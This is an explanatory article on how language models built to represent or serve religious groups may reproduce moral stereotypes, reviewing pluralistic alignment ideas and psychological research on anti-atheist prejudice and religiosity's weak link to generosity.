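# Stereotypes about the morality of religious and cultural groups in language models built to represent them

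## Asking a language model to represent or serve a group

A large language model is a computer program that produces text in reply to text. People use these models to draft letters, look things up and get advice, and some also use them to find out what other people think. A shop can ask a model how its customers would react to a price rise, or a researcher can have one fill in a survey as a retired Polish farmer might. When someone asks what a religious or cultural group thinks about something that involves morals, the model's answer may rest on a stereotype, which is a belief that exaggerates, invents or wrongly generalises a difference between that group and others. Two old stereotypes are that the devout are unusually generous and that atheists are untrustworthy.

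Suppose a British charity is raising money for the survivors of a flood abroad. It asks a model how devout Muslims, Catholics and atheists would respond to the appeal, so it can write a different letter to each group. (According to YouGov's *Bots for good?*, 59% of UK adults oppose AI-personalised donation appeals.) The model replies that the Muslims will give readily because their faith requires it, that the Catholics will respond to a message about compassion, and that the atheists will want figures on cost-effectiveness first.

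These claims go beyond anything the charity has measured, though parts of them may be true and a fundraiser might find them plausible. Islam does make almsgiving a duty, but that doesn't establish how many devout Muslims would answer this letter from this charity. The remark about atheists is worse because it implies a judgement of character, that the others give out of goodness while atheists give only after scrutinizing the charity. If the charity believes this, it will send atheists a colder letter, fewer of them will reply, and its records will then seem to confirm the remark.

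### Where a model's picture of a group comes from

Developers build a language model in two broad stages. In the first, pretraining, the program processes an enormous amount of text, much of it from the web, and adjusts its internal numbers, called weights, to get better at predicting the next word. It learns to describe Catholics, for example, from patterns in that text, which includes what Catholics wrote about themselves and what their neighbours, critics and novelists wrote about them, with little to mark which is which.

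After pretraining, developers tune a model on human preferences. In the best-known method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare the model's answers and pick the better ones. The developer trains a scoring function to predict their picks, then adjusts the model's weights so that its answers score higher. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (Ziems, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) also describes alternatives. Direct preference optimisation trains the model on the picks without a separate scoring function, while Anthropic's Constitutional AI uses another model to judge answers against a written set of principles. Preference tuning probably reduces insulting stereotypes more than flattering ones, because raters will mark down an answer that says atheists lie but may see nothing to correct in one that says devout Hindus are selfless.

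*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) criticises this kind of feedback for a different reason. The feedback trains the model towards the average preference, so disagreement between people is treated as noise. The paper proposes treating that disagreement as information through pluralistic alignment, which means designing AI models to reflect or serve many sets of values instead of one.

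### One question, three kinds of pluralism

Sorensen and colleagues define three forms that a pluralistic model can take. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, explain them by applying each to a single question about car-free streets. We can do the same with the charity's problem by asking whether a household that can spare £50 should send it to the flood survivors, give it to people in need nearby, or split it between them.

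An Overton pluralistic model sets out every reasonable answer. The term comes from political science, where the Overton window is the range of ideas that the public finds acceptable at a given time. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if a significant part of the population would agree with it. On the £50, the model would explain that the need may be greater abroad, that people have special duties to their neighbours, and that splitting the money respects both claims. It would leave the choice to the household. Someone still has to decide how wide the window should be, and a window that is too wide gives fringe positions false weight. Wu and Bodhwani therefore check both how many of the views that people support appear in the answer (coverage) and how many of the views in the answer people support (validity). Adding,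 as "the atheist view", that the household owes strangers nothing would make the answer look broader, but it would also make it less valid if no real body of atheists held that view.

A steerable model can answer from the perspective of a group or viewpoint that the user names. The usual method is a persona prompt, an instruction to answer as a particular kind of person, such as a devout Hindu. Developers can also train the perspective into the model's weights using a group's own survey answers, as Zhao, Xiao and colleagues (2026) do in *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy*. Sorensen and colleagues ask that the reply be consistent with the perspective or follow from it. This requirement is fairly clear for a moral theory, because a strict utilitarian, who wants each pound to do the most good, has a way of deciding about the £50. It is much less clear for Catholics, who disagree with one another.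 In *Exploring Chain-of-Thought Reasoning for Steerable Pluralistic Alignment*, Zhang, McKeown and Muresan (2025) treat the modal answer, the one that the largest number of the group's members gave, as correct. In one of their examples, the model has to answer as a liberal would when asked whether the government should give people in need more help, less, or about the same.

A distributionally pluralistic model matches the spread of answers in a population. If 70% of the population holds an opinion, as Ziems and colleagues put it, the model produces that opinion 70% of the time. Written out, the requirement is

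$$P_M(y \mid x, g) \approx P_H(y \mid x, g)$$

where *x* is the question, *y* an answer and *g* the group. The left side is the model's probability of giving the answer, and the right side is the share of people in the group who give it. If half of Catholics would send the £50 abroad, 30% would give it nearby and 20% would split it, then a hundred runs of the question should return roughly fifty, thirty and twenty. Such a model needs a survey to aim at, and it copies ugly opinions as faithfully as decent ones.

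A stereotype can pass one of these tests and fail another. With the same invented figures for Catholics, suppose that a model with no persona prompt answers "abroad" 40% of the time, "nearby" 40% and "split" 20%. Total variation distance, a standard measure of the gap between two such distributions, is half the sum of the differences, which here is half of 10 + 10 + 0, or 10 percentage points. When a persona prompt tells the model to answer as a Catholic, it answers "abroad" 90% of the time and "nearby" 10%. The prompt moves the model in the right direction, since the Catholics in this example lean towards giving abroad, but it moves the model too far, and the distance rises to half of 40 + 20 + 20, or 40 points. Wu and Bodhwani would call this movement without fidelity. They subtract the distance after steering from the distance before, which gives minus 30 here, so the model represents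 Catholics better without the persona prompt. The model with the prompt would still get full marks if it were scored only on its most common answer.

The persona prompt in this example also caused flattening, which means making members of a group sound more alike than they are. Sorensen and colleagues warn about this when the perspective is broad. Narrower descriptions help only to the extent that there is data on the people they describe. A survey of several thousand people may include a few dozen devout Catholics under thirty, which is too few to do much to correct the model's assumptions about them.

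Averages over too wide a population also mislead by hiding errors about the groups within it. Wu and Bodhwani imagine two groups of equal size, where 80% of one and 20% of the other choose a given answer. A model that swaps the two figures still gets the overall total, 50%, exactly right. Similarly, a model could correctly estimate a country's overall willingness to give but be wrong about whether believers or atheists are more willing.

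### Representing a group and serving its members

The charity wants the model to represent a group, which means standing in for people who are not in the conversation. It can ask the model to estimate what share of devout Muslims would give, for example, or have the model take on the persona of a member and respond to the letter. Serving a group is different because the member is the user and wants help on his or her own terms.

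OpenAI says ChatGPT receives about 70 million questions about religion a week, 45% of them about Islam and 34% about Christianity, according to Evangelicals Now's *70 million religious questions put to ChatGPT each week* (2026). Not all of these questions come from believers, but some other chatbots are designed for believers. *Need spiritual guidance?* (Bharath, 2026) describes GitaGPT, which offers guidance from the Bhagavad Gita, a Hindu scripture, and an app from the Indian guru Sadhguru that answers from a database of his teachings.

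Bharath also describes a family in Chennai whose 27-year-old daughter had died in a car crash. A well-known guru told the mother that karma had caused the death and that she should use it to connect with her inner nature. The mother's sister, who did not object to the idea of karma, thought this was a cruel thing to tell someone in fresh grief, and the family turned to AI chatbots. The guru's reply would pass as an example of what a Hindu teacher might say, but it failed to help a Hindu.

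The harm a stereotype does depends on the model's task. In an estimate about a group, it produces a wrong number, which a survey can reveal. When the model speaks as a member of the group, it produces a stock character, such as an atheist who always asks to see the accounts. Some real atheists are like that, so the stereotype can be detected only across many replies.

When a model gives advice, it can apply a stereotype about a group to an individual user. Suppose two users ask whether to take in an elderly aunt, and one has mentioned being Hindu while the other has mentioned being an atheist. If the model talks to the Hindu about duty and to the atheist about the cost, it has guessed at each user's character. Even an accurate survey would not justify the guess, because an average for Hindus doesn't show what this user cares about. A model can also make the opposite mistake and leave out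 a user's faith when the user would have wanted the advice to address it.

Researchers disagree about whether tailoring answers to a single user counts as pluralism. Ziems and colleagues classify it as steerable pluralism. Wu and Bodhwani keep it separate because a model can predict one person's preferences well without representing a population, and can fit a population well but still give the wrong answer for a particular member. Keeping them separate seems better for studying stereotypes, since evidence that a model doesn't stereotype when forecasting survey responses doesn't show that it avoids stereotyping when giving advice.

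### Religion, values and behaviour

The charity's list of devout Muslims, Catholics and atheists mixes affiliation, which is the religion a person belongs to, with religiosity, which is how religious a person is in belief, practice or identity. Religiosity varies widely among people of the same affiliation; one Catholic may go to Mass daily and another rarely. "Devout Muslims" specifies an affiliation and a high level of religiosity, "Catholics" specifies only an affiliation, and "atheists" specifies a lack of belief in God. If the model predicts larger gifts from the Muslims than from the Catholics, the difference may come entirely from the word "devout".

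People's behaviour can also differ from their values. Someone can think generosity very important and give nothing all year. Psychologists call acts that benefit others, such as giving, helping and cooperating, prosocial behaviour. They study it through self-reports, which ask people what they have done or would do, or through observation, for instance by handing someone ten dollars and a chance to share it with a stranger. Self-reports are easy to collect and can cover years of a person's life. But people tend to remember themselves as better than they were, and a person whose community admires generosity has more reason than most to remember being generous. Observation avoids that problem but covers only a narrow and often artificial situation.

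Economists make a related distinction between stated preferences (what people say they want) and revealed preferences (what their behaviour suggests they want), which Ziems and colleagues apply to language models. Behaviour is not always the better guide. In their example, a user learning a new subject keeps asking the model for direct answers, though hints would help them learn more. The gap between values and behaviour is also present in a model's training text. Scripture and sermons set out what a religion teaches about giving, and a model could easily present that teaching as what its followers do.

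Whether religious people are generous also depends on whom they give to. A person's in-group is the people who belong to the same group, and the out-group is everyone else. Parochial giving is generosity directed mainly at the in-group. Two donors who each give £500 a year are equally generous by amount, but if one of them gives it all to his own congregation, an appeal for flood victims is likely to receive little from him.

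Many researchers study values using moral foundations, a set of moral concerns that psychologists measure by questionnaire. The current version has six. Care is concern about suffering, equality is concern about people being treated alike, and proportionality is concern about people getting what they have earned. Loyalty is standing by one's group, authority is respect for tradition and legitimate leaders, and purity is keeping body and soul from degradation. Respondents rate a series of statements, and their score for each foundation is their average rating of its statements. The scores measure self-reported values rather than behavior such as donating to charity, so a high care score means that a group's members say suffering matters to them.

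To connect one measurement with another, researchers usually report a correlation, *r*, a number from −1 to 1 that expresses how closely the two move together. For a sample of people with religiosity *x* and donations *y*,

$$r = \frac{\sum (x_i - \bar{x})(y_i - \bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum (x_i - \bar{x})^2 \, \sum (y_i - \bar{y})^2}}$$

where the bars mark averages. At 1 the points lie on a rising straight line, at −1 on a falling one, and at 0 there is no straight-line relation. The square of *r* is the share of the variation in one measurement that such a line accounts for, so an *r* of 0.2 leaves 96% of it unexplained. A charity that knew only how devout its donors were would then predict their individual gifts hardly better than if it knew nothing. Nor does *r* establish a cause. Age, for instance, might raise both churchgoing and giving.

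Researchers also use *r* to grade models, by comparing a model's estimates for a list of groups with survey results. Wu and Bodhwani caution that a correlation with survey percentages alone doesn't show that the percentages match, and a formal test for a stereotype has to measure the size of a group difference as well as its direction. Suppose surveys find that 40%, 50% and 60% of three groups would give to the appeal, and a model estimates 20%, 50% and 80%. The model ranks the groups correctly but triples the differences between them, and the correlation is still 1.

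## What people assume about the morals of believers and atheists

In 1689 the philosopher John Locke argued for religious toleration but excluded atheists, because he thought promises and oaths could not bind people who denied God. Many people still share his worry. *Do You Believe in Atheists?* (Gervais, Shariff and Norenzayan, 2011) cites a 2007 poll in which only 45% of Americans said they would vote for a well-qualified atheist for president, lower than for any other minority candidate on the list.

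Developers train language models on text by people who hold such assumptions, so it matters what the assumptions are and how strong they are. Polls measure them crudely, because respondents want to look fair and may not know their own intuitions. Psychologists have therefore borrowed a logic puzzle in which participants don't have to give an opinion about atheists.

### The conjunction task

The puzzle comes from the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. *The robustness of anti-atheist prejudice as measured by way of cognitive errors* (Giddings and Dunn, 2016) describes the original 1983 version. Participants read about Linda, who is 31, single and outspoken, and who studied philosophy and cared a great deal about discrimination as a student. They then ranked statements about her by how probable they were, and 85% ranked "Linda is a bank teller and is active in the feminist movement"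 above "Linda is a bank teller".

That ranking can't be right, because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller. If *T* stands for being a teller and *F* for being a feminist, then

$$P(T \text{ and } F) = P(T) \times P(F \mid T) \le P(T)$$

since the last factor, the probability that a teller is a feminist, is at most 1. Suppose 1,000 women fit Linda's description and 30 of them are tellers. Even if 29 of those 30 are feminists, 29 is fewer than 30. Psychologists call the mistake the conjunction fallacy. People make it because the sketch sounds like a feminist and doesn't sound like a bank teller, and they answer by resemblance instead of counting.

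To study religion, researchers change the sketch and the label. For example, participants read about a man who does something terrible and choose whether he is more likely to be (A) a teacher or (B) a teacher who does not believe in God. Other participants, picked at random, read the same sketch, but their option B is a teacher who is a religious believer. Option A is correct in both versions. If people erred only because they were careless about probability, both groups would err equally often. When people choose B more often in the atheist version, the sketch must have fitted their picture of an atheist better than their picture of a believer.

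No participant sees both labels, so no one has to compare atheists with believers or feel that their tolerance is being judged. The task measures the stereotype only by comparing the two groups of participants, so it can't identify which individuals hold it.

### Distrust of atheists

Gervais, Shariff and Norenzayan first tried this on 105 students at the University of British Columbia, in one of the least religious parts of North America. They described a man named Richard who backed his car into a parked van, pretended to leave his insurance details because people were watching, and later took the money from a wallet he had found when nobody was looking. The students often made the error when option B described Richard as an atheist, but seldom when it described him as a Christian or a Muslim. For a fourth group, option B was "a teacher and a rapist", and the error rate did not differ significantly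 from the rate for the atheist option. With about 26 students in each group, this is weak evidence that the two rates are equal, but the gap between the atheist and Christian options was large.

A follow-up separated distrust from plain dislike. Some students read about a different Richard, who had flaky skin and a constant drip of mucus. Other students had rated him about as unpleasant as the cheat but much less untrustworthy. Only 3.4% made the error of calling this Richard an atheist. The stereotype seems to be specifically that atheists will cheat when they can get away with it, which is close to what Locke thought. In another of the studies, students who believed more strongly in God made the error more often with an atheist target. That link disappeared when the researchers controlled for how strongly each student agreed that people behave better when they feel God is watching. The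 researchers acknowledge that such an analysis can't establish causation.

These findings all came from North America. In *Global evidence of extreme intuitive moral prejudice against atheists*, Gervais, Xygalatas and colleagues (2017) gave the task to 3,256 people in 13 countries, using a more extreme description of a man who tortured animals and later murdered five homeless people. After adjusting for country, age, sex, social status and belief in God, they estimated an error rate of 58% when the label was "atheist" and 30% when it was "religious believer".

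The gap was widest in the United Arab Emirates (71% against 24%), Singapore (75% against 29%) and India (77% against 34%). It was also clear in some quite secular countries, including the Netherlands, the Czech Republic and China. In the United Kingdom it was 48% against 30%. Finland was the exception, at 29% against 27%, and had by far the largest sample, with 993 participants. New Zealand's difference, 43% against 31%, was in the same direction as most countries' but less conclusive. Hallin, Västfjäll and Andersson (2017), in *Bias against Atheists and Religious Persons in Sweden*, later repeated the experiment with 268 Swedes and also found no significant difference, so the exception may extend beyond Finland. Most of the 13 samples consisted of students, and 69% of participants were women, so the national figures are not estimates for whole populations.

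The most surprising result was that atheists themselves seem to share the stereotype, though perhaps in a weaker form than the headline figures suggest. Those figures come from the researchers' statistical model, which predicted that people who put their belief in God at 0 out of 100 would make errors 52% of the time for the atheist killer and 28% for the believing one. But the prediction also depends on believers' answers, because the model fits one trend across all levels of belief. When the researchers analysed only the 553 participants who had answered 0, the rates were 61% and 50%. The gap shrank from 24 points to 11, but it was still very probably real.

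### The serial helper

Asking people about a serial killer reveals only half of what they assume. They may link atheism with murder and have no particular view of believers, or they may think so well of believers that atheists look bad by comparison. Dayer, Aswamenakul and colleagues (2024) separated these possibilities in *Intuitive moral bias favors the religiously faithful* by describing a "serial helper" to match the serial killer. He puts out water for birds as a boy and later fosters stray cats. As an adult he brings food and clothes to homeless people every week, and when it is very cold he sometimes offers homeless families his spare room. Participants then make the usual choice between a teacher and either a teacher who believes in God or a teacher who does not.

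The researchers recruited people online and kept 744 valid responses from the United States and 358 from New Zealand. Half the participants read about the helper and half about the killer.

| Story and country | Error rate, believer | Error rate, atheist | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helper, United States | 60% | 4% | 56 points |
| Helper, New Zealand | 49% | 5% | 44 points |
| Killer, United States | 18% | 64% | 46 points |
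| Killer, New Zealand | 27% | 45% | 18 points |

People in both the United States and New Zealand made the error significantly more often for the atheist killer than for the believing one, so the inconclusive New Zealand result of 2017 may have been due to sample size. For the helper, the pattern reversed and the difference was larger. Dayer and colleagues calculate that Americans were 19.4 times as likely to make the error for a believing helper as for an atheist one, and New Zealanders 12 times as likely. Americans were about 3.6 times as likely to make it for an atheist killer as for a believing one. Colin Holbrook, one of the researchers, concluded in the university's announcement (UC Merced (2024)) that the stereotype of the moral believer may be "the more important force".

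The ratios make the contrast look starker than it is, though, because a ratio becomes very large when its smaller number is close to zero, as 4% is. In percentage points, the American gaps are 56 for the helper and 46 for the killer, a modest difference. The helper's gap is more than double the killer's only in New Zealand. People chose the expected label about equally often in both stories. 60% of the Americans made the error for a believing helper and 64% for an atheist killer. The stories differ in how often people chose the unexpected label. Nearly a fifth of the Americans who could choose a believing murderer did so, but almost nobody chose an atheist who takes in homeless families.

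That finding is still important, but it differs slightly from the claim that "faith is linked to goodness more than atheism is linked to evil". It suggests that people have trouble picturing an atheist as exceptionally kind. Someone with this stereotype who was writing letters for a flood appeal could leave atheists off the list without thinking them wicked.

The pattern was stronger among more religious participants, as one would expect if they were partly favoring their own group. But participants with little or no belief showed it too, so favoritism can't fully explain it. Whether believers actually help more is a separate question, and Dayer and colleagues call the evidence on it mixed.

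### What an error shows

The researchers infer what people believe about atheists from a difference in error rates. There are several objections to this inference. The helper story is good evidence against one of them, that people link the killer with atheism only because he is abnormal and atheists are a minority, not because of their views on atheists' morals. A man who houses strangers is also unusual, so if people were just matching unusual traits, they should have linked him with atheism too, but only 4 or 5% did.

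In a supplement to the 13-country study, Gervais and colleagues tested whether people distrust anyone they know only by what he rejects. They gave 394 Americans the description of the killer and varied what he did not believe in. The error rate was highest, at 55%, when he did not believe in God. It was 38% for global warming, 32% for horoscopes, 26% for evolution and 25% for the safety of vaccines.

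The influence of each group's size in the population is harder to rule out. When Gervais (2014), in *Everything Is Permitted?*, offered a range of labels for a killer, participants made the error 48.6% of the time for an atheist, 21.1% for a Christian, 10.0% for a Muslim and 2.3% for a Jew. The gap between Christians and Jews probably arises because "Christian" seems a safe guess about almost anyone in a mostly Christian country, not because people think Christians are nine times as murderous. Error rates therefore seem to mix moral stereotypes with a sense of which groups are common, which makes comparisons between religions unreliable. Group size can't explain the result for atheists, who are fewer than Christians but drew more than twice as many errors.

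Giddings and Dunn directly tested whether the relative numbers of religious and non-religious people affect these judgments. They gave 100 students in Nottingham the story of Richard and the wallet, and 60% made the error for an atheist, against 8% for a religious person. The students then saw a table of how many people in England and Wales were religious, and answered again. Some saw the true census figures, some saw figures altered to make the two groups equal, and some saw figures with a non-religious majority. Errors for the atheist fell only slightly, to 52%, but errors for the religious person rose to 36%.

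No table of percentages can make option B correct, so the students who switched to it were not calculating the probability of a conjunction. They may have read the question as "Is this man religious or not?", a natural reading when the options differ only in that respect. If so, choosing B was more a guess about the man than a logical error. Gervais's interpretation still holds, since people still guess that the cheat is an atheist, but the error rate also depends on what else they have in mind when they answer.

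The commonness of belief does not seem to explain why the helper's gap was wider than the killer's. If people tended to add "believes in God" to a description of anybody, that would widen the gap for a good man and narrow it for a bad one. The two gaps should then differ less in New Zealand, where UC Merced notes that 49% of respondents to the 2018 census reported no religious belief, but they differed more there.

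A deeper objection is that a participant may find that a killer sounds like an atheist and still think that hardly any atheists kill. Inferring what participants think atheists are like from what they think killers are like requires figures that the task doesn't collect. Gervais, Shariff and Norenzayan have some evidence that the two views are not sharply separate. They asked 40 students to choose between a religious and an atheist candidate for a job. The students preferred the religious candidate as a daycare worker and leaned towards the atheist as a waitress, a job that other students had rated as needing less trust. Wright and Nichols (2014), in *The Social Cost of Atheism*, used moral appraisals instead of a logic puzzle and found that both Christians and atheists judged atheists more harshly than they judged Christians. So the stereotype affects judgements about individuals as well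 as guesses about a villain's identity, although a hypothetical hiring decision by 40 students is weak evidence.

In the 2011 research, however, 49 Americans who did not believe in God rated the trustworthiness of atheists directly, and they rated atheists no lower than people in general. The data don't show whether they were hiding or unaware of a prejudice that the conjunction task would have revealed, or whether they had no such prejudice and the task picks up a cultural cliché that a person can know without accepting.

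*Belief in belief* (Gervais, McKay and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people have a general preference for faith. It relied on the tendency to judge a bad side effect of an action as more intentional than a good one. In the study, 3,804 people in eight fairly secular countries read about a newspaper editor who publishes a story purely to make money, knowing that it will change some readers' minds about God. The odds of participants saying he intended the change were 1.42 times as high when readers lost their faith as when they found it, which suggests that participants saw losing faith as the worse outcome. Atheist participants showed the same tendency. The researchers concede that people may have imagined different articles in the two versions, or thought the editor was breaking a social norm in one of them, and that the results of their earlier conjunction task also have other possible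 explanations. Similar results from two unusual tasks are reasonable support for a general preference for faith, but they add little evidence about whether people expect an atheist to cheat them.

The stereotype also appears with less extreme characters, but it is weaker. Gervais and colleagues gave 205 Americans a description of a woman who leaves a restaurant without paying. The error rates were 31% for a woman who did not believe in God and 19% for one who did. That gap of 12 points compares with 38 points for the serial killer among American students. These experiments did not include an ordinary helper, such as someone who gives £20 to a flood appeal, so it is unknown how far the favourable stereotype extends to everyday kindness.

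The kind of offence matters as well as its gravity. In *The Limits of Antiatheist Prejudice*, the same task gave the opposite result for people who harm animals: participants attributed the harm to believers more often than to nonbelievers. A further experiment suggested that this was because participants expected believers to rank humans further above animals than nonbelievers do. People's picture of believers is evidently more detailed than "good at everything", and a researcher who tests a language model with only one kind of wrongdoer could easily miss this.

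### How believers see themselves

Religious people also apply the favourable stereotype to themselves. *Religious people internalize stereotypes about moral superiority* (Dolan, 2019) describes three surveys by the psychologists Sarah Ward and Laura King, with 1,667 participants in total. Ward and King found that religious people see themselves as highly moral partly because they see their religious group as highly moral and themselves as typical members of it. Participants who were more religious also tried harder to appear moral to others.

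Surveys of this kind can't rule out the reverse, that people who already think well of themselves come to think well of their congregation too. In either case, the stereotype may have shaped what devout people report about their own generosity, so a language model's estimate that agrees with those reports may only reflect the same assumption. Ward also told Dolan that she couldn't compare different religions.

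Ward and King went on to study behaviour in *Moral self-regulation, moral identity, and religiosity*. They note that self-reports link religion to morality, but that studies of what people do have given this link only limited support. They suspected that religious people might act on their moral self-image mainly when something threatens it. In their experiment, 992 participants wrote about either a time they had behaved immorally or their last route to the grocery store, then had a chance to donate to charity. More religious participants tended to give more if they had recalled a misdeed, but religiosity made no difference among those who had described their route.

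## Whether religious people help others more

In Ward and King's experiment, more religious participants gave more to charity only if they had first written about a misdeed. Some other researchers have found that religious people give more in general, others that they give more only to fellow believers, and others that they give no more than anyone else. *Religiosity predicts prosociality, especially when measured by self-report* (Kelly, Kramer and Shariff, 2024) is a meta-analysis, which statistically combines many results into one estimate. It covers almost 60 years of this research, with 701 results from 237 samples and 811,663 participants, and antisocial behaviour counted as the reverse of prosocial behaviour.

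The correlation between religiosity and prosocial behaviour was 0.13 overall, but 0.15 when participants reported their own behaviour and 0.06 when researchers measured it directly. The overall figure is closer to 0.15 because more of the research relies on self-reports.

In his doctoral dissertation, *God Salience Increases Christians' Generosity to Both Ingroup and Outgroup Members*, Kelly (2022) concluded from an earlier version of the analysis that the studies differ too much to say firmly how strong the link is. He also complained that they rarely make clear who would receive the help.

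### The size of the difference

Religiosity accounts for about 2% of the variation in self-reported helping (0.15 squared is 0.0225) and less than 0.5% in observed helping, so neither correlation would help much in guessing how generous a particular person is.

To make the figures more concrete, imagine a town where half the people are believers and half are not, and where generosity in each half follows a bell curve of the same width. A correlation of *r* then corresponds to a gap between the two averages of

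$$d = \frac{2r}{\sqrt{1-r^2}}$$

where *d* counts standard deviations, the usual unit for how widely the members of a group vary. If we pick one believer and one non-believer at random, the probability that the believer is the more generous of the two is

$$P = \Phi\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value. For *r* = 0.06, *d* is 0.12 and the probability is 53%. For *r* = 0.15, *d* is 0.30 and the probability is 58%. If religion had no connection with generosity, it would be 50%. In money, if gifts to the flood appeal had a standard deviation of £50 within each half of the town, the average believer would give £6 more than the average non-believer at 0.06, and £15 more at 0.15.

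This is a simplification, because religiosity is a matter of degree, few places divide evenly between religious and nonreligious people, and donations don't follow a bell curve, since many people give nothing and a few give a great deal. Comparing the most and least religious people would also show a wider gap. If generosity rises steadily with religiosity, someone two standard deviations above the average in religiosity would be more generous than someone two standard deviations below it 57% of the time at a correlation of 0.06, and 67% of the time at 0.15. The less religious person would still be more generous in a third or more of these pairs.

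A link this weak also helps explain why individual studies disagree. A study needs about 2,200 participants to have an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.06 at the usual threshold for statistical significance. Smaller studies will often miss a real link of this size.

### Why self-reports and observed behaviour differ

Kelly and colleagues discuss three possible explanations for the gap between 0.15 and 0.06. One is that laboratory measures miss much of what religious people do. A participant who keeps all the money in a ten-minute game may cook at a homeless shelter every week because his congregation asks him to, but the congregation plays no part in the game. A single decision is also a noisy measure of how generous someone is, and noise weakens correlations.

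The noise would have to be severe to explain the whole gap, though. A correlation shrinks with the square root of a measure's reliability, the share of its variation that reflects real differences between people. For noise alone to lower the correlation from 0.15 to 0.06, measures of observed behaviour would have to be only about a sixth as reliable as self-reports. Kelly also cites research in which people who gave more in such games were more generous outside the laboratory too.

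Alternatively, religious people may overstate how much they help. They tend to think of themselves as highly moral, and Kelly cites several studies in which more religious people described themselves more flatteringly. If they overstate their helping, 0.06 is closer to the truth than 0.15.

Self-flattery may also inflate both measurements. People who want to look good may exaggerate how often they pray as well as how much they give, at least where others admire prayer. The correlation would then partly reflect differences in how much people exaggerate, and might have little to do with religion itself.

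Donation records could help to separate these explanations. If laboratory studies miss real generosity, religious people's records should show about as much giving as they report. If religious people overstate their giving, the gap between reported and recorded giving should widen with religiosity. Testing whether people also exaggerate their religiosity would require an independent measure, such as a count of who attends services. If counted attendance predicted reported giving much less well than claimed attendance did, self-flattery would be a likely reason.

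Researchers can also ask people about the help they receive. PsyPost's *Scientists use cutting edge analysis to determine whether church attendance really boosts charitable acts* describes research by Bulbulia and his colleagues, who asked participants whether family, friends or the wider community had given them time or money in the past week. They reasoned that if attending services makes a community more helpful, its members should receive more help, and that people should report this with less bias than their own good deeds. However, churchgoers may get most of that help from one another, so the measure can't show how they treat outsiders.

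### Galen and Saroglou

The psychologist Luke Galen had raised both problems, self-flattery and favouritism towards fellow believers, in a long review in 2012. He concluded that the belief that religion makes people prosocial is a fallacy. He distrusted self-reports because religious people inflate them, and ratings by friends and relatives because the raters know who is religious and share the stereotype. When researchers observed behaviour and found a link between religion and helping, he attributed it mostly to favouritism. In a largely Christian country like the United States, people assume that a stranger is Christian unless told otherwise, so a Christian who gives to an anonymous stranger may think he is giving to a fellow Christian.

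Saroglou, in *Is Religion Not Prosocial at All?* (2012), agreed with much of this but thought Galen had gone too far. He accepted that religious people inflate their self-ratings. However, when researchers statistically control for the wish to look good, the link between religiosity and self-reported helping weakens but does not disappear. Saroglou thought this justified caution about the size of the link, but not dismissing it.

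Saroglou made a similar point about ratings by other people. Some raters in Saroglou, Pichon and colleagues' *Prosocial Behavior and Religion* (2005) were work colleagues, and raters in other studies were teachers. These people probably knew little about the religious views of the person they were rating. Galen had stated that the raters in the 2005 research did know, and Saroglou replied that nothing in the article supported this. It seems that neither could be sure. The 2005 article described peer ratings as only indirect evidence of behaviour.

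Saroglou answered the charge of favouritism by describing an experiment in Belgium. As psychology students left a laboratory, a woman posing as an older student asked each of them to spend half an hour on a questionnaire for her thesis. Half agreed, and the more religious students were more likely to agree. Only 43% of people in Belgium believed in God, so the students would have had no particular reason to think that the woman was religious. But they had answered questions about religion earlier, and Saroglou conceded that this might have reminded them of religious norms.

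Saroglou's other evidence is weaker. He cites a Canadian survey in which atheists and agnostics said they gave 1.7% of their income to social charities, compared with 3.1% for regular churchgoers and 3.8% for fundamentalists. The survey excluded gifts to churches and missionary work, the most obvious form of favouritism, but the figures are self-reported. He also analysed a survey of about 43,000 people in 23 European countries and found that those who had studied teaching, care work or medicine were the most religious, averaging 3.3 to 3.4 on a seven-point scale, while those who had studied engineering or science averaged about 2.7. A career takes more commitment than answering a questionnaire, but women are more likely to enter the caring professions and tend to be more religious, so the difference may have more to do with sex than with generosity.

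Saroglou also argued that the stereotype is probably accurate to some extent because even non-believers think believers are prosocial. This isn't convincing, because people can absorb a stereotype from their culture without having observed anything that supports it. Even atheists in the 13-country study made the conjunction error more often for an atheist killer than for a believing one, which isn't evidence about who commits murder.

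Part of the dispute is about what "prosocial" means. Saroglou didn't think an act has to benefit everyone equally to be prosocial, since giving up time or money for a fellow Catholic is still a sacrifice. Myers, in *Reflections on Religious Belief and Prosociality* (2012), another reply to Galen, likewise questioned the idea that giving to one's own group isn't prosocial. But the charity with the flood appeal needs to know whether religious people give to strangers abroad, and on that question the two sides agreed more than their conclusions suggest. Saroglou had called religious prosociality "minimal", meaning that it requires little sacrifice and reaches people close to the believer more than strangers or outsiders.

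They also disagreed about what it means for religion to be responsible for an effect. Galen pointed out that reminders of religion seem to work through ordinary psychological processes, such as the fear of authority, and that reminders of secular authority can have the same effect. Saroglou replied that religion still influences people when it works through such processes. Both can be right, since a congregation may make its members more generous by giving them friends who expect generosity, and a secular club with similar expectations might do the same.

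Galen also complained that researchers often group convinced atheists with people who are only vaguely religious, so a low average for the "non-religious" may not describe atheists. Saroglou reanalysed five of his own data sets and found that highly religious people scored higher than firm non-believers in all five, though the pattern in between varied. But the data were self-reports and stated intentions about helping members of one's own group, so they don't answer Galen's two main objections.

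### Giving with and without religious labels

Researchers have to vary what people know about the recipient to separate general generosity from favouritism. Hallin, Moche and colleagues did this in *Who is generous and to whom?* (2024), with 1,719 people in Sweden, the United States, Egypt and Lebanon. They used a version of the dictator game, in which one player receives money and alone decides how much to share with the others. Each participant divided 100 Swedish kronor, about $10, among themselves and three other players, and had to give away at least one krona.

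Each of the six rounds had new players. In one round, the participant learned that the three players were a Christian, a Muslim and an atheist. In the others, the participant learned only details such as their hobbies, favourite film genres or political ideologies.

When participants didn't know the players' religions, religious Americans gave away 64.6 kronor on average and atheists 62.9. In Sweden, religious participants gave 64.0, atheists 62.0 and agnostics 66.3. None of these differences was statistically significant. In the round with religious labels, religious Americans gave 69.2 kronor and American atheists 61.8, while religious participants in Sweden gave 70.6 and atheists there 60.5, and these differences were significant.

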